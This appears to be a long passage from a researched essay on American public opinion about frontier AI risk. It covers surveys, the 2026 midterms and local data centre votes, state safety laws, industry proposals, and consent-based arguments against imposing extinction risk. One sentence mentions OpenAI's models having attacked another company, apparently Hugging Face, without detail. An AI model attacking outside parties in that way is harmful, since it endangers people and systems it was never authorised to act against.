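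Only one of the four statements the study used to measure perceived risk was about extinction. The others were about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86) but agreed that it may harm future generations (5.07). Average support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI was higher than average belief that extinction was likely, so many of the ban's supporters must have had other reasons, or thought extinction unlikely but still worth preventing.

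People who said they trusted governments on AI were less likely than others to want a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, and so saw less need for restrictions. Trust in government predicted more support for a slowdown only after controlling for trust in AI companies and AI itself. The main measure of trust in government also relied partly on whether respondents thought governments had the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them to use that power well.

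The study cannot show that fear causes support for restrictions, because it measured both at the same time. People who already favour a ban may exaggerate the danger to justify it. Agreement bias could also account for some of the link, since all the statements about risk and bans were worded in the same direction. But the bias seems to have been small. Respondents answered separate questions about whether they supported and whether they opposed regulation to slow AI down. Fully consistent answers would have added up to 8 on average, and the actual figure was 8.3.

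In more recent figures, trust in AI appears to have only a modest effect on support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. By August 2026, Republicans were 12 points more confident than Democrats, but only 5 points less likely to want strict regulation of AI (57% compared with 62%).

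### Which features of a rule attract support

In July 2026, Lundgren and Tallberg reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* an experiment on which AI rules people prefer. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features vary independently, this design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure the appeal of each one separately.

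Safety mattered most when people chose between two proposals. A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. People also preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as strong. The 12-point figure slightly understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time.

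That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the eight in ten voters who favoured a careful approach in Fox's poll. Respondents had to weigh safety against two other features, and both aims sounded worthwhile. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, though the results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left those people out. The proposals were about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not frontier development. But the preference for safety was nearly the same in all three areas, so it may well extend to frontier development too.

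As in the AIMS study, people who saw AI as risky put more weight on safety. So did those who thought its consequences were unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. Political ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg, unlike Bullock and colleagues, found no link between trust in government and support for regulation. This may be because they asked only whether AI needs regulating, not whether people would slow or ban it. Perceived risk is the more dependable predictor because it was linked to people's views in both studies, which asked different questions in different countries.

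Support for regulation in general was highest in China, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States. But Chinese respondents did not clearly prefer safety to innovation, because the difference was small enough to have arisen by chance. Many may want the state to direct AI without slowing it.

Any moratorium that bound both American and Chinese laboratories would need an international agreement, but neither country's public showed much enthusiasm for international rules. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

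## How public fear reaches elections, laws and company decisions

Most people who fear powerful AI will never meet anyone who builds it, so their fear can restrain AI companies only through other people. Voters first have to care enough about AI for it to affect their votes. Candidates then have to take positions that attract those voters, the winners have to pass a law, and companies have to change what they do because of the law.

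Public fear can affect decisions before it changes any votes or laws. A politician may act because she expects an issue to lose her votes soon, and a company may change its plans to head off a law. Both still depend on someone believing that voters might punish inaction.

### How often policy follows opinion

American policy tends to move with public opinion. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed earlier studies and found that opinion had affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, with larger effects on issues the public cared about. But policy can move toward public opinion without matching what the majority wants. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with state law on 39 policies and found that the two matched only about half the time.

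The best-known account of how opinion and policy interact is Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People rarely have an exact level of policy in mind, but they can tell a pollster whether they want more or less than they have. If *P* is the current level of policy and *P\** is the level the public would like, the answer to the pollster measures the difference:

*R* = *P\** − *P*

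When the public wants more of a policy than it has, politicians who watch opinion have a reason to provide more. As they do, the gap shrinks and people stop asking for more, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. Wlezien found that demand fell in this way in American opinion on defence and social spending.

In Wlezien's thermostatic model, the 65% of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI were reporting *R*, the gap between the policy they want and the policy they think they have. We can't tell from their answers how strict a rule they want. The figure could also fall without anyone becoming less afraid, if the government acted or if people believed it had. Wlezien developed the model for budgets, which change every year and make the news. Voters may not notice a rule about how companies test their AI systems, so the model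 could describe AI policy poorly.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, doubt that ordinary people have much influence on policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how much the outcome depended on the views of middle-income Americans and of people at the 90th percentile of income, and on the positions of interest groups. After they accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect.

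Critics mostly dispute the inference, not the data. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that, for this reason, the statistical model would badly underestimate the middle's influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. Gilens replies that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real power, and would find this out as soon as the two groups disagreed.

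Rich and poor Americans might disagree about AI, since the poor are much more pessimistic about it than the richest, though that does not show that the rich want weaker rules. Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time, so popular safety standards may not become law soon. A bill can fail at many points in the American system, which gives the status quo an advantage regardless of public opinion.

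### How much AI matters to voters

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll of early June 2026 put AI among their top two issues, although 27% thought it likely to cause human extinction. Jain reports that a quarter of voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two, so only about 2% did both. About 7% of those who expected extinction therefore ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made voters hardly more likely to rank AI as a top issue.

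Some of these voters may not have thought through what they told the pollster. Others may believe it but not see how their vote could help. Jain thinks the danger will seem theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how much overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it. But if the public acts only after a crisis, it will probably be too late to prevent a catastrophe, unless a smaller accident comes first.

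AI ranks low among political issues, but its importance has been growing. Blue Rose Research's slides *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, which draw on surveys from December 2025 to March 2026, ranked it 29th of 39 issues but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. It was still a minor issue in mid-June. *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,012 likely voters for the online news outlet Puck, found that 1% called AI the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second. The cost of living was first or second for 46%.

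Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get the rules they want on subjects few voters follow, because legislators then hear mainly from lobbyists. He also argued that this advantage shrinks when the public starts paying attention. If he is right, a modest rise in public attention to AI could matter more than a further rise in the share of people who fear it.

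### Why one poll found 1% and another 56%

Two figures that circulated after the November midterm elections seemed to contradict each other. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The headline of *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (EPIC, 2026), a post by a privacy group that quotes the website Tech Insider, put the share of voters who cited AI at 56%.

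The 56% probably comes from the exit polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Cygnal appears to have asked voters to choose one issue, whereas an exit poll that asks whether something was a factor lets them say yes to any number of things. Someone who voted mainly because of grocery prices, but also disliked the data centre planned near her town, would count towards the 56% but not the 1%.

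The two polls also asked about different things, one about AI and the other about data centres. A voter can oppose a data centre that she may have to live beside without having any view on superintelligence. This difference accounts for part of the gap between 1% and 56%.

A third survey falls between the two. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose up to five issues that affected their vote for Congress. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), which reports the results, lists six leading issues, from the cost of living at 60% to immigration at 30%. AI is not among them.

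| Survey (2026) | What voters could choose | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, June | The single biggest issue | 1% |
| Puck, June | The two biggest issues | 4% |
| The Argument, May–June, reported by Jain | Their two top issues | 6% |
| Navigator, November, reported by Xu and colleagues | Up to five issues affecting their vote | Not among the six leading issues |
| Cygnal, November, reported by Mills | What drove their vote | 1% |
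| Exit poll, November, reported by CBS News | Whether AI data centres were a factor | Major factor for over half |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said that a majority of voters had called data centres "a top issue", which sounds like a ranking. None of the poll questions measured whether AI changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

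### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. By November 6 they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House of Representatives, according to Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*

On the same day, towns and counties in ten states voted directly on data centres. Mills cites a count from Ballotpedia, an election encyclopaedia, in which the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a broader count of 47 measures, of which the restricting side won 46. Few were close, and the restricting side's median share was about 77%. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents overturned four rezonings by about 80%, although the developer's deal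 had reportedly collapsed months before.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The measure's text did not mention data centres. Across all 47 measures, the side favouring restrictions averaged 76% of the vote when the words "data center" appeared on the ballot and 64% when they did not. Measures without those words may also have differed in what they proposed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

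These contests involved about 260,000 votes, whereas more than 100 million people voted in each of the previous two midterms. They also took place where opponents had already organised or a project was nearby. But the opposition extends beyond those towns. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) cites an NBC News Election Day poll in which about three-quarters of voters opposed building data centres in their communities.

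The AI industry tried to influence the congressional races through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that they spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

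Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Republicans backed by the network that wants stricter rules also lost, which suggests that their party affiliation hurt these candidates more than their position on AI did.

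In the scorecard from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election had "booster" ratings for their records on AI. These ratings don't show that they lost because they were boosters. Newsweek would have to compare them with more sceptical Republicans in equally competitive districts, because if nearly all the Republicans in such districts were boosters, nearly all the losers would be too, even if AI had no effect on the vote.

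The landslide has simpler explanations. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. Most voters also seemed exhausted by President Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to the other leading candidate, Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that the district's voters rejected the cause.

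### Electricity bills or fear of AI

Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centres were the part voters could see. Other reporters also found mostly local motives. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over the previous year.

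In Puck's June survey, 62% of respondents opposed a data centre to power AI, and 53% opposed one for services such as online searches and video streaming. This suggests that the mention of AI added roughly 9 points, and that most of the opposition was there without it. Large majorities believed that data centres strain the power grid (78%) and use too much local water (74%).

Concern about AI could account for a larger share of the opposition to data centres, because many people now associate any data centre with AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, guardrails on AI reduced opposition to local data centres by a third, so concerns about AI may have accounted for up to a third of it. But those guardrails included help for displaced workers, so some of that third was about jobs rather than losing control of AI.

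Job loss is probably the most common of these concerns. In Blue Rose Research's March survey, 79% were worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. More people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year (56%) than that they would lose one for any reason (52%), which is inconsistent as a forecast because the second group of cases includes the first. Mentioning AI seems to have made people more worried about losing a job.

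Some voters have a more general unease that is harder to separate from the fear of god-like AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Newsweek's webinar that voters were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and slipping out of their control. Members of Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought executives' own warnings had reinforced such anxieties. People with any of these worries can vote the same way on a zoning measure.

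Voters who feared superintelligence also had less of a choice between the parties. Newsweek's scorecard found that Democrats and Republicans in Congress had similar average views on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The super PACs did not make the choice clearer, since their advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

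Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Michigan, was an exception. He called for a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He described AI as the most important issue in the election, but tied it to jobs and affordability, so his victory does not show that Michigan voted for a ban.

Public pressure had its clearest effect on what politicians promised about data centres. The Democrats who won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas had all promised moratoriums on new construction, Mansoor reports. All three states are centres of the building boom, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican who lost in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democrat re-elected in Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Such similar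 shifts in both parties are hard to explain without pressure from voters.

A pause in data centre construction could slow frontier development a little by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. But a company could build in another state or train its next model in an existing data centre, and zoning rules do not require the model to be safe.

### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the slowdown that AI executives requested in September 2026, but on September 29 he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so despite its name, the accord does not single out systems that outperform humans.

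Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to hire their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check against.

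Public opinion may have encouraged the White House to act five weeks before an election, but it does not explain the timing well. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in February as in September. Since February, however, OpenAI's models had attacked another company and industry leaders had asked for restraint. Public opinion did not determine the form of the response either, since voters clearly preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones.

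Politicians can also influence what voters think. Gabriel Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, found that people more often adopt the policy positions of politicians they already support than choose politicians for their positions. Fewer Republicans said by late September that AI was moving too fast. If Trump's opposition to a slowdown caused that decline, he helped reduce the public pressure on himself to support one.

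### State laws and the fight over preemption

States have gone further than the federal government in imposing binding rules on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

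These laws connect public concern to rules that companies must obey, but the rules mostly require disclosure. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a more capable model. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. A year later he signed the milder law, which Anthropic had endorsed. Public opinion on AI had changed much less than the bill had, so the lighter burden on companies is the likelier reason he signed.

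Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, threatens even the milder laws. A federal standard can set a minimum that states may add to or a maximum that they may not exceed, and the dispute is mostly about maximums. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, which is why Leading the Future still wants Congress to pass a single set of national rules.

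The midterms made a national ceiling harder to pass without Democratic votes, but they did not give Democrats enough seats to impose strict rules on their own. Ending debate on a Senate bill usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers (67 senators and 290 representatives). The early count gave Democrats 54 senators and 259 representatives, so they would usually need some Republican votes to pass a law on frontier development, and more to override a veto by Trump.

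Such a law has broad support. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that voters in the same survey backed more regulation to protect against AI's risks by 48 points, almost the same as the 50-point margin for stopping data centres from raising energy costs. The 48-point margin may be inflated, because the survey presented more regulation as one side of a debate between progressives and conservatives, and its published results have no category for people who were unsure. Still, voters appear to want both kinds of rule about equally, though they have so far been much more successful in getting candidates to promise the one about data centres.

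### What the companies did

The companies' political spending brought them little visible return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million of the roughly $100 million it started with.

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic announced a delay to its next large training run.

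OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much better at such tasks without predicting text any better, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more powerful.

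OpenAI made its proposal less than four weeks after the election, but the timing is weak evidence that voters caused it. The Hugging Face attack and the industry's own calls for a slowdown would have given OpenAI's leaders reasons to propose limits even if nobody had voted on a data centre. Fear of stricter laws may have been another reason, and a limit that companies set among themselves could make such laws seem less necessary.

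Campaigners have also turned to the courts, a route that does not depend on the issue's salience. On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and uses the companies' own warnings against them, according to the Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

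A judge can order a company to stop an unfair practice regardless of how many voters object to it. But under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet that test by showing that it diverted its own resources to counter the practice. The non-profits could try that argument, but they would still have to persuade the court that training a powerful model is an unfair business practice.

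## Whether developers need the public's consent to take the risk

The non-profits that sued the AI companies in November had to fit their complaint into consumer law. Many people who fear god-like AI have a simpler objection: nobody asked for their consent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, blames governments. In *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, Bove (2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone alive.

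Four premises turn this objection into an argument:

1. Companies that develop frontier AI impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk must be able to justify it to the people who bear it.
3. If those people widely refuse the risk, the justification fails.
4. People do widely refuse it.

If all four premises are true, the companies should not carry on as they are while people still refuse the risk. The argument does not need a high probability of disaster, since a man who aims a hundred-chamber revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger wrongs her even if only one chamber is loaded. But anyone who thinks superintelligence poses no danger at all will reject the argument at the start.

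The evidence that people refuse consent comes from polls. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of American adults wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that it is safe and that people can control it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Yet voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll clearly preferred safety standards to a general ban. Americans seem to reject superintelligence that has not been shown to be safe, but to accept frontier development under strict rules. Their refusal can therefore justify conditions on what companies build, but it hardly justifies ending all frontier development.

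### When one person may endanger another

Professional risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, with each harm weighted by its probability. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this rule leaves out who gains and who suffers. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 otherwise, so under the rule the manager should send him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse, because sacrificing the repairman would be unfair.

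Supporters of the rule reply that following it saves the most lives in the long run, because good and bad luck even out over thousands of decisions about things like seat belts. Hansson answers that some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large to even out. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to make later decisions.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. The right is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it. He calls the difficulty of saying what overrides it the exemption problem. On this view, the companies developing superintelligence have to justify endangering people, and the public does not first have to prove that it will kill anyone.

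In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats fear itself as a reason to prohibit some acts. As a libertarian who wanted very little government, he asks why the law should not let people harm others as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. He answers that some harms frighten people even when they know they will be compensated. If anyone could break another person's arm for a price, everyone would live in fear, and those who were never attacked would get no compensation for it. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such attacks.

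Compensation would be even less useful in the case of human extinction. Nozick suggests that people could benefit from compensation for their own deaths by selling the right to it while alive. But no buyer would survive human extinction to collect, so the right would be worthless.

Nozick, however, does not think fear alone justifies a ban. An act must also threaten someone's rights, or nervous people could ban anything that frightened them. He also concedes that if people can get used to a danger, their fear is not a very deep reason to prohibit it. Many Americans may not feel much fear anyway, since Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that most worried little about AI in daily life. The consent argument depends less on fear, because people can refuse a risk without being afraid of it.

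Nozick also found a gap in theories of rights. Everyone who drives slightly endangers other people, so some chances of killing a person must be too small to violate her rights, but he could find no principled way to say how small. These theories count even the theft of a penny as a violation, so they have no obvious place for a minimum. Safety regulators have still had to set a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

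### How the risk compares with what Britain tolerates

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. When an activity endangers the public for the good of society, a chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and large benefits do not normally excuse it. A chance below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, people may have to tolerate the risk for the activity's benefits, provided that the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. This scheme is still central to the decisions of the country's nuclear regulator, the ONR.

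Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. If the danger is the same every year, a total probability *p* over *t* years gives an annual risk of

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*t*)

For 5% over ten years, the result is 0.51%, or about 1 in 195. That is some 50 times the British limit.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% within 10 years | 0.51% | 51 times the limit |
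| 1% within 10 years | 0.10% | 10 times the limit |
| 5% within 100 years | 0.05% | 5 times the limit |
| 0.1% within 10 years | 0.01% | At the limit |
| 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | Half the limit |

Anyone who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster above about 0.1% in the next decade thinks AI exceeds the British limit. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5%, though without a ten-year deadline. Superforecasters' estimate from the same year was 0.38% by 2100, which averages about 0.05% per decade and is below the limit. Whether AI exceeds the limit therefore depends first on whose estimate is right.

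It also depends on treating a guess like a measurement. Engineers can estimate a plant's risk partly from records of how often its pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for superintelligence.

A third assumption is that limits meant for industrial sites should apply to companies that train AI models. HSE describes its limits as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense and says that they "rarely bite", partly because most industries keep risks far below them. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. Public concern also tends to make a hazard unacceptable before its risk reaches the limit.

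The comparison treats the risk as belonging to the industry as a whole. A single company could argue that its rivals would build the same system anyway, so its own work adds almost no risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers increasingly measure this marginal risk against a baseline, but they choose different baselines. Five companies could each call their own contribution negligible while together they endangered everyone. Nozick discusses acts that are harmless enough individually but dangerous in total, and thinks the public may limit the total without banning every act.

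Developers rarely publish a figure that anyone could compare with the British limit. They mostly use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. A threshold sets the point at which a company must act, but it doesn't measure how much risk remains afterward.

The comparison is lenient in one respect, because the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to one person's chance of dying and takes no account of everyone dying at once. Under a separate guideline for disasters, HSE considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A common way to extend this guideline to larger disasters is to make the limit ten times stricter for ten times as many deaths. For eight billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. No one could show that a technology met that limit, and HSE intended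 the guideline only for major industrial sites.

Developers also could not afford to buy people's consent to an annual risk of 0.5%, an option Nozick considers for smaller risks. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, companies would owe each American more than $50,000, or about $17 trillion in total, every year. By comparison, Bove reports that analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026.

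### Companies as judges of their own risk

A British nuclear operator must convince a regulator that its plant is safe enough. In frontier AI development, most of the people who decide whether the risk is acceptable profit from taking it.

Russell thinks the chief executives see the danger and would each like to stop racing, but that investors would remove anyone who stopped alone. If he is right, the problem is worse than ordinary bias, because even an executive who honestly concluded that the risk was too high could not act on that conclusion and keep the job.

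Executives would receive a much larger share of the gains than most people, which weakens the argument they could make that they will be careful because they and their families would die with everyone else. Someone who stands to make a fortune and shape history might accept a 5% chance of death that a nurse with little to gain would refuse. Competition also favours optimists, because the company that most underestimates the danger has the least reason to slow down.

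In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 3% of Americans said they had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% said they had little or none. This distrust makes consent harder to obtain. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation usually relies on the surgeon's account of the danger, and most Americans are unwilling to rely on AI executives in that way. Their distrust does not prove that the executives judge the risk badly, and some of it probably comes from worries about jobs or privacy.

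A conflict of interest calls for a judge who does not profit from the decision, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, but it does not by itself require the public's consent. The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore easier to accept than the full consent argument, since even people who think the public understands little about AI can agree that companies should not assess their own work.

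### Why one objector cannot stop everyone

If developers needed the agreement of every person they endanger, a single refusal would stop them, and the same rule would stop nearly everything else. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates", in which anyone in a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and they could forbid that person to heat a house with coal.

Hansson proposes that others may put a person at risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He reaches this rule by correcting simpler ones. Allowing any risk that brings a greater benefit to somebody would let a factory poison its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. Allowing only risks that benefit the person in danger would ban cars, because a stranger's driving is of no use to her. Hansson therefore lets people trade risks, as drivers do when they accept risks from one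 another. The risks can also differ in kind, as when two towns each live beside a factory whose products the other uses. He requires the system to be fair because a society could otherwise make one class do all its dangerous work and leave that class barely better off than if it lived alone.

Driving passes Hansson's test fairly easily, since most people both cause the danger and benefit from the roads. In frontier development, however, a handful of companies create the risk, and hardly anybody else can impose a similar one on them. The companies could still pass if the benefits of AI were shared fairly among the people in danger and were large enough to make up for the chance of dying, but they have not shown this.

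His rule also weakens the consent argument's premise that widespread refusal defeats the justification. The rule depends on whether a system works to a person's advantage, not on whether she thinks it does. A company could satisfy it while most people still refused the risk, so the premise needs other support.

### A say for everyone affected

Democratic theory can support the claim that developers need the public's consent. *All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to a rule in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian that "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, defends a modern version, in which everyone whose interests a decision might affect should help make it. This version would give the public a say in whether to risk extinction, since few decisions affect more people.

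One objection to requiring consent is that companies affect outsiders all the time without asking them. A new supermarket may ruin the grocer across the road without needing his permission. But the grocer had no right to keep his customers, whereas people have a right not to be killed. Deciding whether humans keep control of their future is also much closer to an act of government than to opening a shop. The principle therefore makes more sense as a claim to a say in the laws that govern developers than as a claim to vote on each training run.

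Having a say is also weaker than having a veto. A person who is outvoted has still had her say, so a majority can block a technology but a single objector cannot. This avoids the society of stalemates and gives widespread refusal a force that it lacks under Hansson's rule.

The clearest attempt to turn this reasoning into policy is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" agreement of two kinds:

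- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The prohibition would still stand if the public said no, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. People might refuse because they did not want machines to take their work or run their affairs, even safely. "Buy-in" is a vaguer word than "consent", but the organisers seem to mean much the same by it. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". A signatory writing for the British defence think tank RUSI also describes the condition as public consent. The condition is easy to overlook, and the opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) mentions only the scientific one.

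The first names on the list include the AI scientists Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and Steve Wozniak. They also include Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right and Susan Rice, who served under Democratic presidents. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed too. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signatories are self-selected, so the total is weak evidence of public opinion. Their range of political views is more informative, because the signatories agree on very little else.

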